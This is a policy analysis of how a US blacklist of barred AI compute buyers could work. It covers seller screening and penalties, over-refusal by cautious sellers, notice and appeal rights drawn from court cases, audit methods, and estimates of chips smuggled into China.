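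*Prepaid contracts.* At $2 per chip-hour, a year's rental of 900 H100s costs about $15.8 million. If Plover paid in advance and lost access after four months, about $10.5 million would remain. The provider could refund that balance if Plover were on the Entity List, which doesn't freeze a company's money, but would have to put it in a blocked account if Plover were on the SDN list. Contracts should allow suspension without compensation when the government lists a customer, but also promise a refund for unused time so that the provider doesn't profit by cutting customers off.

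### Reporting the match and telling the customer

The EAR does not generally require a seller to report an order it has refused, but the Treasury's sanctions rules require US firms to report a rejected transaction within ten business days. Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to report high-risk customers and to record every decision to grant or deny compute above the threshold.

Under a compute list, sellers should have to report confirmed matches and cases they can't resolve within a day or two, because a buyer that one reseller refuses can try another the same afternoon. If sellers reported every flag, officials would spend most of their time on innocent companies.

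With a public list, the seller can tell the customer which entry it appears to match and which documents would disprove the match. An honest company can then clear up the mistake by sending its registration number. The seller could still withhold any other red flags, since a smuggler could use them to prepare a better story. US law forbids banks to tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report about it, and a similar ban would make sense for confidential entries on a compute list.

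Explaining a refusal is different from helping the customer get around it. Container Manufacturing told its Russian customer that the payment problem was due to the "embargo on Russia". The next month it asked whether the customer would reissue its orders in the name of a partner, Mondaq reports.

A wrongly refused customer may sue. The law behind most US sanctions protects anyone who acts in good faith to comply with them. The Export Control Reform Act appears to have no such protection, so a chip seller depends mainly on its contract. Banks are legally protected when they report a customer, but not clearly when they close the account. A compute law should state that a seller who refuses in good faith owes no damages, though this would bind only US courts. Chinese companies, for example, could still sue under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which allows suits against firms that carry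 out foreign restrictions that China considers discriminatory.

### Penalties for a wrong sale

BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 for each violation of the EAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg date the dollar figure to January 2025, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still showed the 2025 adjustment in August 2026. Deliberate violations are crimes, each punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's export privileges.

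If Kestler had been a front for Kestrel, the maximum civil penalty for its $30 million order would have been $60 million.

The German manufacturer Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence between September 2020 and September 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that the penalty was half the value of the exports. That is at most a quarter of what BIS could have sought. BIS gave Bosch credit for cooperating, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute because Bosch had reported itself, cooperated fully and corrected the problem. The products were made outside the United States, so the case is also a warning to foreign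 server makers and resellers.

Cadence Design Systems, which sells tools for designing chips, received an administrative penalty of $95 million in July 2025 over exports to Entity List parties in China. Total civil and criminal penalties in BIS's cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq. Koren and Spicher counted seven export enforcement actions so far in 2026, six of which stemmed from Entity List violations.

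BIS may suspend penalties for smaller sellers. Plexon, a Texas neuroscience company, agreed to a $1.7 million penalty for selling about $180,000 of brain-recording equipment to a listed Chinese military research institution. BIS suspended the whole penalty for five years and will waive it if Plexon completes an outside audit and commits no further violations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology*.

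### Why sellers refuse too many customers

A seller that supplies a barred buyer can lose millions of dollars, but one that turns away an innocent customer loses only the profit on the sale. Suppose a reseller earns a 3% margin on Kestler's order, or $900,000, and would owe the maximum penalty of $60 million if Kestler proved to be barred. The reseller breaks even if the chance of that is:

$900,000 ÷ $60 million = 1.5%

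It should therefore refuse any order it thinks has more than a 1.5% chance of being illegal, even though up to 98.5% of the customers it refuses at that threshold would be innocent. If it expected a penalty of half the order's value, like Bosch's, the threshold would be 6%. A chip designer with a 50% margin could tolerate a 25% risk of the maximum penalty. The calculation assumes BIS catches every illegal sale and leaves out the threat of losing export privileges, but it shows why resellers with thin margins have the most reason to refuse.

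According to The Straits Times, BIS advises that any transaction with a listed party carries a red flag, so a cautious seller may refuse to sell that party goods it is still allowed to buy. Sellers are also getting less help with doubtful cases. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen, and that pending bills could raise fines further.

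#### Nvidia's approved buyers in Asia

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of approved customers in Asia after stricter checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of its previous customers there failed the first review. Nair writes in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* that most of those that failed were "neo-clouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia's staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, with oversight from the Commerce Department. Excluded companies could make changes and reapply.

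The report relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Nvidia did not immediately respond to Reuters, and The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* says the company had not commented publicly.

Some of the excluded companies may have been diverting chips, and others may have failed to explain who their users were, so the exclusions don't prove that Nvidia was too strict. But Nvidia has not published its criteria, so an honest company has to guess what to change. The Next Web suggests that an operator could lose its place because of a shareholder it cannot easily explain, and that its business may go to Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia may lose little while other customers are waiting for the same chips.

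An official blacklist might reduce this kind of exclusion by making it clearer whom sellers may supply. But it could increase exclusion if officials punished sellers for missing front companies that weren't on the list, because sellers would then keep private lists as well.

#### What happened with banks

Banks have faced similar incentives under anti-money-laundering rules. A small money-transfer business or a charity working in a war zone brings in modest fees but needs expensive checks, so many banks find it cheaper to close the account. In 2018, Congress's auditors estimated from a survey that 80% of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, though not all of these closures were because of money laundering.

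Large compute customers have an advantage over bank customers because their orders are valuable enough to pay for a proper investigation. But a rejection is harder for them to get around, because Nvidia has few comparable competitors, while a company that loses its bank account can apply to dozens of other banks.

#### Possible remedies

A *safe harbour* would protect a seller from penalties if it completed specified checks and the customer still turned out to be barred. The reseller in the example could then accept Kestler's order without worrying about the remaining 1.5%. But barred buyers would learn what the checks were and prepare for them, and some sellers would stop looking once they had completed the required checks. The protection should therefore not apply if the seller knew the truth or ignored a red flag.

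Legally protecting sellers who refuse in good faith makes it even easier for them to turn customers away. To limit this, the law could protect only sellers who had told the customer about the match and given it a chance to respond. If the blacklist entry is confidential, the seller could refer the match to the government instead of telling the customer.

A *deadline for a government answer* would help with cases the seller can't resolve. A British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money, for example, can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead without committing a money-laundering offence. A refusal gives investigators another 31 days, which a court can extend.

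BIS's existing deadlines are longer. Its regulations give it 30 days to issue an advisory opinion and 90 days to decide on a licence, unless the case goes to the President, and BIS can pause the 90-day period while it waits for information. A customer that needs chips for a project may give up before BIS answers.

For compute, the result of a missed deadline should depend on whether the seller can undo the transaction. If officials haven't answered after seven working days, a rental could begin, but a chip sale should stay on hold while the case goes to a more senior official with a second deadline. Sellers should also report how many large customers they refuse and why, so that the government can see whether its penalties are making sellers refuse buyers it never meant to bar.

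## Giving listed parties notice, appeal and removal

A company that loses compute because of a blacklist can complain that it was mistaken for a listed company or that it should never have been listed. Kestler, the German company whose name resembles Kestrel's, would make the first complaint. Alibaba, whose Singapore unit BIS listed in November 2026, makes the second. A compute scheme needs a separate procedure for each, because an official can settle the first by comparing registration numbers, while settling the second means reopening a judgement that may rest on secret intelligence.

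### Customers who are not on the list

Kestler has no entry to remove, so it cannot use BIS's removal procedure in section 744.16 of the EAR. It would have to clear itself with every seller that flagged it. People who share a name with someone on a sanctions list have much the same problem. OFAC cannot remove them because they are not listed, so someone with a false alert on a credit report has to dispute it with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate.

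Airline passengers can clear their names once for all airlines. Under a redress programme that the Department of Homeland Security started in 2007, a traveller sends in identity documents and gets a number to enter with each booking. If the department finds that the traveller was mistaken for someone else, it also adds them to a list of cleared people. Congress's auditors found in 2014 that the average case took about 42 days, down from about 100 two years earlier. The department has said that around 98% of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watch list, so most have no listing to reverse.

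A gun buyer whom the FBI turns down can ask why and challenge the record. A 2018 law gives the FBI 60 days to decide the appeal. In 2010, it reversed about a fifth of the denials that buyers appealed, some because it had confused the buyer with someone else and some because the record was wrong. Buyers who expect to be confused with someone else again can let the FBI keep their details and get a number to give to dealers. But when the FBI moved its appeals examiners to new checks during a rush of gun sales in late 2015, about 7,000 appeals piled up.

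A compute scheme could adopt the clearance number. A government office would confirm that Kestler is not Kestrel and issue a certificate tied to Kestler's registration number and owners, which any seller could look up. Sellers that relied on it in good faith should face no penalty. The certificate should lapse if the owners change, because a barred buyer might otherwise acquire a certified company to use its certificate. Six weeks is too long to hold up a chip order, but an office dealing with a few hundred large customers should be able to answer within two or three working days.

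BIS sometimes lists an address without a name, for instance when several listed companies use it, and the restrictions then apply to every company there, including innocent ones. Under section 744.16, the owner or operator of the address can ask BIS to remove it, but the section gives tenants no such right. A compute list that included addresses should let tenants apply for an exemption, since one data centre may house dozens of unrelated companies.

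### Asking BIS to remove an entry

A party on the Entity List can ask the End-User Review Committee to remove or change its entry. CustomsMobile reproduces the regulation that sets out most of the procedure.

1. The company writes to the committee's chair with its reasons and any supporting information. BIS requires the request to be in English.
2. The chair passes it to all the member agencies.
3. The committee votes within the same 30-day limit as for a new listing, but removal must be unanimous.
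4. An agency that dislikes the result can escalate it, as it could with a new listing. The company cannot.
5. A Commerce official tells the company the decision in writing. It is final, and the EAR's ordinary appeals process does not apply.

Removal can take much longer than the formal deadlines suggest. Under the executive order that governs disputes between the agencies, an agency has five days to escalate a case and each of the two boards above the committee has eleven days to decide it, so a disputed request could reach the President in about two months. BIS listed Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, in July 2020. Its parent, Esquel, complained in August 2021 that the US government could not offer a "concrete timeline" for removal, Just Style reports, and the company was still on the list in July 2022. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, was removed sooner. BIS listed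 it in February 2024 over the use of its technology for surveillance in Egypt, and removed it that October after it had changed its management and left dozens of countries.

The unanimity rule makes removal much harder than a majority rule would. If each of five agencies had an 80% chance of supporting a request and they decided independently, a majority would support it 94% of the time, but all five would do so only 33% of the time. Agencies influence one another, so the real gap is probably smaller.

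A listed company also has to argue without knowing much about the case against it. The procedure does not require the committee to disclose its evidence, meet the company or explain a refusal. Its reply only has to state the decision and that it is final. Sandvine could at least change the business practices that BIS had objected to, but a company listed because it might divert chips in future has less that it can change.

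The committee also reviews the whole list to check whether the grounds for each listing still apply and whether names and addresses are correct. BIS says it does this every year. The review could help a company that never applies for removal, but the company has no part in it.

If the suspended Affiliates Rule returns, a company restricted only because of its owners will also be able to ask for an exemption.

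### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally lets US courts check whether an agency had enough evidence and explained its decision properly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from that review. Changji Esquel tested what court review remained when it sued over its listing, which BIS had based on a finding of forced labour in Xinjiang that the company disputed.

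In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the company could still argue that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To win, the company had to show that BIS had plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute; an ordinary misreading of the law was not enough. The court upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have suspended the listing during the case.

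The company pointed out that the Act's instruction to keep a list mentions threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human rights. The court replied that another provision lets Commerce take any other action needed to carry out the Act, whose stated purposes include protecting human rights. By the same reasoning, BIS would have considerable room to list compute buyers on new grounds if it could connect those grounds to one of the Act's purposes.

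The company also argued that BIS had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. The court doubted that it could enforce a regulation in this kind of case, and said that, either way, it would not examine whether BIS's facts or explanation were adequate. A listed company that denies the allegations therefore has almost no chance of getting a court to consider its denial under the statute.

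The ruling left open whether BIS must give a company notice and a hearing before listing it. Changji Esquel made a constitutional claim in its lawsuit but did not rely on it when asking for the injunction. US courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims unless its text is clear, and the Act excludes only review under the APA, so a company with constitutional rights could probably still bring that claim.

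Congress could allow ordinary judicial review of a compute list under the Administrative Procedure Act. It already does this for the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and it lets the government show the judge classified evidence in private in those cases.

### Rulings on other lists

One of the leading American precedents, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), concerned a barred-buyer list for alcohol. A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a named woman, and the Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a chance to be heard. A public list of barred compute buyers would work much like those postings. Lower courts now apply a test called "stigma-plus", which requires that the government damaged a party's reputation and also either took away a legal right or largely shut the party out of its trade.

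#### Unclassified evidence

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese executives, bought four wind-farm companies near a Navy training area in Oregon, and the President ordered it to sell them on security grounds. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government did not have to disclose its classified evidence.

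The same court applied that principle to the Pentagon's list in August 2026. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, had challenged its listing. While the case was pending, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with additional evidence it had not first shown Hesai. A listing makes a company ineligible for certain government contracts and grants, and the court treated that loss as the "plus" in the test. Judge Garcia explained in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon had to disclose its unclassified evidence and give Hesai a chance to answer before the decision became final. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted or show that its answer would have changed anything. But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon followed the proper procedure.

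DJI, the Chinese drone maker, had lost a similar argument four days earlier. It argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, and did not rely on its exclusion from contracts. Its claim was hard to believe because one witness before a congressional commission credited DJI with 90% of the world's consumer drone market.

#### The quality of the evidence

DJI won on another point. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation for one of its findings, and the trial judge had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and other parts of the record. Judge Garcia held in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. He sent the case back for the trial judge to read the classified explanation and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should see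 any of it. A company on the Entity List could not make this argument, because it depends on a kind of court review that the Export Control Reform Act rules out.

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, got off an earlier version of the Pentagon's list in 2021. The Pentagon had based the listing on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award to its founder for services to Chinese socialism. A judge found this evidence too weak and suspended the listing, and the Pentagon removed the company two months later. In August 2026, another judge barred the Pentagon from keeping the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec on the list during the company's lawsuit because the government lacked evidence, according to CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*.

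Xiaomi and WuXi got practical relief because a judge could review the evidence, whereas Hesai won only a better procedure. A compute law that guaranteed notice but barred courts from reviewing the evidence would therefore do little to help a company that officials were determined to list.

#### The no-fly list

*Latif v. Holder* (2014) concerned how the passenger redress programme treated travellers who might actually be on the No Fly List. Thirteen US citizens whom airlines had refused to board applied for redress and received letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed. A federal judge in Oregon ruled that they had no effective way to challenge a listing and ordered the government to create a procedure to give them notice and reasons. The government then told seven of them that they were not on the list.

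Under the revised procedure, US citizens and permanent residents who are denied boarding can find out whether they are listed and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. Another appeals court accepted this procedure for the remaining plaintiffs in 2019, even though the government withheld some of its reasons and evidence. A short summary can therefore be enough notice, at least in the United States.

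#### Kadi in the European Union

EU courts have been more demanding. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him for alleged links to al-Qaeda. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the measure in 2008 because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The court accepted that officials need not warn someone before a first freeze, since the person could move the money, but it required them to give reasons at the same time or soon afterwards.

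The EU then sent Kadi a summary of reasons and kept him on its list. In 2013 the court ruled in his favour again, because officials had given no evidence for any of the reasons. By that time the UN had removed him from its own list. If the EU adopted a compute list based on US intelligence, its officials might have to persuade the US government to share enough of that intelligence to defend each entry in court.

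### Foreign and domestic companies

The D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no rights under the US Constitution. The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about foreign organisations operating abroad. The Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate in the United States, so this was not an obstacle for Hesai or DJI. The Entity List includes companies anywhere, and many of them may have no constitutional claim.

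A foreign company may not need much of a presence in the United States to have a right to due process. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit accepted that an Iranian opposition group qualified because it had an office in Washington and an interest in a small bank account. A foreign developer that had prepaid for 1,000 H100s in Texas might therefore have a better claim than one renting the same chips in Malaysia, although no court appears to have decided this.

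American companies have full constitutional rights, including free speech. In February and March 2026, the President and the Secretary of War designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a hearing. It also found that the designation was arbitrary and violated the procurement law used to justify it. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three challenged actions. Days before the designation, the Secretary had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply the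 government.

The Anthropic measures restricted a seller, not a buyer, and the ruling comes from a single trial court. In April, the D.C. Circuit had declined to pause a Pentagon declaration against the company, though it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm during the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Still, officials who want to bar an American company from buying compute should expect a court to examine their evidence, their motives and whether they let the company respond first.

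### Alibaba's objection

The day after BIS filed the listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba repeated that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and said it would "seek all legal avenues", according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. No lawsuit over the listing had been reported by the end of November 2026.

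The public evidence about Apex is limited. Corporate records show that Speedmatrix, one of the Megaspeed companies, pledged network equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024 as security for obligations under a contract. This proves a financial relationship, but an ordinary loan or supply deal could also explain it. MSFusion, another of the seven listed companies, denies any shareholding link with Megaspeed or outside control, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Checking the share register could test the shareholding claim, but BIS did not have to ask MSFusion about it before the listing.

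Alibaba's statement doesn't fully answer BIS, because BIS listed Apex for the risk that it would divert chips, not for having diverted any. A removal request would need to show why Apex is unlikely to divert chips in future, for example with an independent count of any chips it holds and a record of who has used them. In court, the *Changji Esquel* ruling would probably prevent Alibaba from disputing the facts. A constitutional claim would depend on whether Apex itself has property or a presence in the United States, since Alibaba's own American business may not count.

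Alibaba has a stronger case against its separate listing by the Pentagon, which it challenged in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon's blacklist*, the company says it gave the department detailed evidence, never received a reply, and learned of the decision from the Federal Register. The *Hesai* decision two months later supports Alibaba's complaint about procedure, though the California court hearing its case does not have to follow a Washington court's ruling.

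On 26 October a judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction, but only against a rule that denied Pentagon contracts to companies that share Alibaba's lobbyists (Reuters, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Alibaba stays on the Pentagon's list while the court considers the evidence. Even if Alibaba wins, the Entity List entry for Apex will remain.

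### Speed and secrecy against a hearing

The government's best argument for acting without warning is that a company can use the warning to evade the restrictions. In the Hesai case, the Pentagon said companies might move assets into new entities or hide their owners. More simply, a chip buyer with 30 days' notice could rush to take delivery of everything it had ordered. The Supreme Court once allowed officials to seize a yacht without a prior hearing, partly because the owner could have sailed it away, and a shipment of chips is at least as easy to move.

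Officials also need to protect their sources. If the only evidence that Heron is buying for Kestrel is an intercepted call, Heron could work out from even a careful summary which phone is being monitored. An agency that had to disclose the evidence might choose not to list Heron.

A hearing lets a listed company present evidence that officials often lack, such as a lease, share register or chip inventory that explains a suspicious pattern. The company is also the only party with a strong reason to look for mistakes, because the official who proposed the listing has little to gain from finding one. Giving reasons for each listing and following a fair procedure should also make foreign governments more willing to enforce the list.

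Courts have not accepted that advance notice always risks evasion. Garcia required the Pentagon to give a "particularized" explanation of why notice to Hesai would lead to evasion, and noted that Hesai already knew the department was interested in it. Megaspeed also knew it was under investigation, so BIS could have sent the company the unclassified evidence before the listing without tipping it off.

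The danger of giving notice first also depends on how much compute the customer is renting. If a cloud customer gets 60 days' notice and keeps 900 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed, it could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, less than a fifth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A customer with 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ in about a month. Giving notice first is reasonable for a rental just above BIS's threshold, as long as the customer can't add capacity in the meantime, but it is much riskier for a very large rental.

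### Comparing the safeguards

The delays in the table are rough estimates for a compute list with few entries.

| Safeguard | What the listed party gains | Cost in delay | Cost in disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | It knows what to answer | Several weeks if notice comes before the listing; none if it comes with it | Shows what officials suspect |
| Unclassified summary | It can respond to the substance of secret evidence | Days or weeks while agencies agree on the wording | May point to a source |
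| Security-cleared advocate | Someone on its side sees the secret file | Weeks or months | Low if the advocate keeps the secret |
| Independent reviewer | Someone who did not make the decision reconsiders it | One to several months | Only to the reviewer |
| Expiry date | Officials must justify the entry again | None at first; staff time at each renewal | None |
| Temporary listing, then a hearing | A prompt chance to get off the list | None for the government; the party is restricted while it waits | Reasons come out after the restriction has begun |

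Notice with reasons achieves the most for the effort it takes. If officials give it on the day of the listing, it causes no delay, and a specific reason such as "Apex supplied servers to a listed company in March" would let the company send the relevant records. The Megaspeed notice gave the same reason for all seven companies.

A security-cleared advocate is useful when nearly all the evidence is secret. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers who read the secret material and argue for the party barred from seeing it. Once they have read it, they generally can't discuss it with that party, so they may miss an innocent explanation only that party could give. An advocate for a listed company could spot that the intelligence concerned another company with the same name, but might not know why the listed company had paid a particular supplier.

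Independent review matters most where courts can't examine the facts. The UN created an ombudsperson in 2009 for people on its al-Qaeda sanctions list. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee objects or the matter goes to the Security Council. Under BIS's rule, by contrast, a single agency can prevent a removal. An American reviewer could have a security clearance and the power to order removals, and only the President could overrule those orders, in writing.

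A temporary listing followed by a hearing is the best compromise for chip sales and the largest rentals. Officials would publish the listing with their reasons and give the company the unclassified evidence within a week. The company would have three weeks to respond, and a reviewer would decide by day 60. The listing would lapse if there were no decision by then.

This still harms a company that turns out to be innocent. At $2 per chip-hour, 900 H100s provide about $2.6 million of computing time over 60 days, and a start-up that lost them for that long might lose its customers too. The company should be able to ask for an earlier decision if it can show that the wait would ruin it, and the government could compensate it when officials had no reasonable basis for the listing.

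Listings upheld at the hearing should also expire, perhaps after three years, unless the committee renews them by majority vote, the same threshold as for a new listing. A single agency could then no longer keep a company on the list indefinitely by opposing its removal.

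## Checking whether the screening works

A blacklist succeeds if barred buyers get less compute than they otherwise would and pay more for it, and if few lawful buyers lose orders because of the list. A government has to measure these results as well as audit sellers' screening procedures, because the list can fail even if every seller follows the procedures.

### Measuring success

| Aim | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
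|---|---|---|
| Less compute | What listed parties own or rent, compared with similar unlisted parties | Listed parties hide it |
| Higher cost | Black-market price divided by the ordinary price of the same chip | Strong demand raises black-market prices too |
| Few lawful buyers refused | Share of refused customers whom a later review clears | Most refusals leave no public trace |

Researchers could test whether listing reduces a company's compute by comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones before and after the listing date. The comparison would be imperfect because officials tend to list fast-growing companies. A company that expects a listing may also stockpile chips, so its purchases can fall long before its computing does.

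Prices are easier to observe. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an AI research institute's study of chip smuggling, puts resale prices for smuggled chips at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case in its database, a seller resold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million. In another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a 28% markup. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within a few months. Tighter enforcement could explain the increase, but so could a general shortage, so black-market prices have to be compared with ordinary prices. Markups may also fail to reflect screening of barred companies that rent chips abroad, because those companies may not pay one.

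A regulator could pick 50 refused customers at random each year and have an independent reviewer investigate each one fully. This would also cover customers who gave up without complaining.

### Auditing the sellers' checks

Avellar and Grunewald propose a system for auditing chip exporters that would work like this:

1. The exporter fills in a standard attestation form for each customer above a set size. It confirms that it screened the customer against all the relevant lists, verified the beneficial owners, and resolved and documented any red flags.
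2. It uploads the form and a supporting report from an accredited auditor or screening platform to a BIS website.
3. Software reconciles the forms with export licences and shipment records, including invoices and counts of serial numbers. It flags any large customer without a form, and any form that names the wrong site.
4. BIS officers review every high-risk submission, sample others and decide whether to act.

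Neither the website nor the accreditation scheme exists yet.

The reconciliation in step 3 is the most useful part because it could catch an exporter that avoids scrutiny by not reporting a large customer. But US shipment filings only cover goods leaving the United States, so if a Taiwanese factory ships servers to a reseller in Malaysia, there may be no US filing to compare with the form. For those shipments, BIS would need foreign customs data or sales reports like the monthly ones it now requires from some suppliers in five countries.

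Auditing a random sample of customer files is a good way to find careless sellers, but it can easily miss an individual barred buyer. Suppose a provider has 500 large customers and skipped the ownership check for 25 of them. An auditor who picks 60 files at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one skipped check. But if one of the 500 customers is a front for a barred company, the sample has only a 12% chance of including it, and the auditor might still not recognise it.

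An exporter that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. BIS could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself and charging exporters a fee.

#### How well the methods might work

Avellar and Grunewald rate each method against three kinds of adversary: well-funded state-linked buyers, commercial buyers using shell companies, and brokers set up to supply barred users. They rate a method "high" if all three would find it difficult to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and "low" if a moderately resourced buyer could. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and nobody has tested them in a trial.

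| Method | What it checks | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents | Location | Low |
| Live video inspection | Location | Medium |
| Visit to the data centre | Location | High |
| Recalling random chips at short notice | Location | High |
| Timing a chip's replies to nearby servers | Location | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | Buyer | Medium |
| Audit of those checks | Buyer | Medium |
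| Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Use | Low |
| Audit of the computing power a provider supplies | Use | Medium |

All three methods with a high rating check where the chips are. This is a problem for a barred-buyer list because a barred company can use a chip over the internet even when the chip is in the right building.

Location checks are still worth having for sales. Officials could recall chips at random by picking serial numbers and giving the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or trade office. The disruption should be small, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. An American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 controlled chips a year, according to one study. Another check estimates a chip's distance from how long it takes to reply, since a signal needs longer to travel further. This cannot track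 a chip that is still in a warehouse or on a ship. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of timing checks at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version, and a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

The audit of computing power is more relevant to rentals. Twice a year, the provider would report each large customer's total operations, and the auditor would compare those totals with the bills. Avellar and Grunewald, like Egan and Heim, think providers would also need to share information.

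### What BIS can afford

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not fully close its resource gap. They also blame outdated technology. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024 to oversee exports of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts, and its current headcount is unclear.

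A compute list with a high threshold would need only a small part of that budget. If there were 1,000 large customers worldwide and a full review of each took 40 hours, about 22 people could do the work in a year. Visiting sites abroad or lowering the threshold would cost much more. Hiring may be a bigger obstacle than money, since a good reviewer has to understand both corporate ownership and data centres.

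### How many chips reach China

Researchers have made several estimates of the number of restricted chips smuggled into China. These estimates are the best available evidence on outcomes, but they reflect the whole system of US controls, especially the country rules, and don't show how many of the chips went to companies on the Entity List.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). Later work builds on this estimate. Part of their evidence was 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

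Epoch AI's estimate is more recent and covers smuggling up to the end of 2025. It uses H100-equivalents, which convert other chips into H100s according to their speed. Epoch AI worked it out in two ways:

- *From the export side*, it added up the chips in public allegations from 2024 and 2025, reduced the total for claims that might be wrong, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.
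- *From the Chinese market*, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, and scaled the result up for buyers that bypass the market. This gave about 700,000.

Blending the two gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI assumed a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If known cases accounted for 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and 1 million at 10%.

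The export-side evidence also depends heavily on two cases. The allegations in Epoch AI's table add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which the Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from the difference between the at least 136,000 processors the company reportedly imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

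In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a higher figure, estimating that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 million B200s and 2.1 million H200s, using the power rating of the chip alone. A whole server draws more power, about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, which would make 1.5 gigawatts equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count, so it is unclear which conversion is right.

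| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, published by CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, as Tom's Hardware reports it | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |

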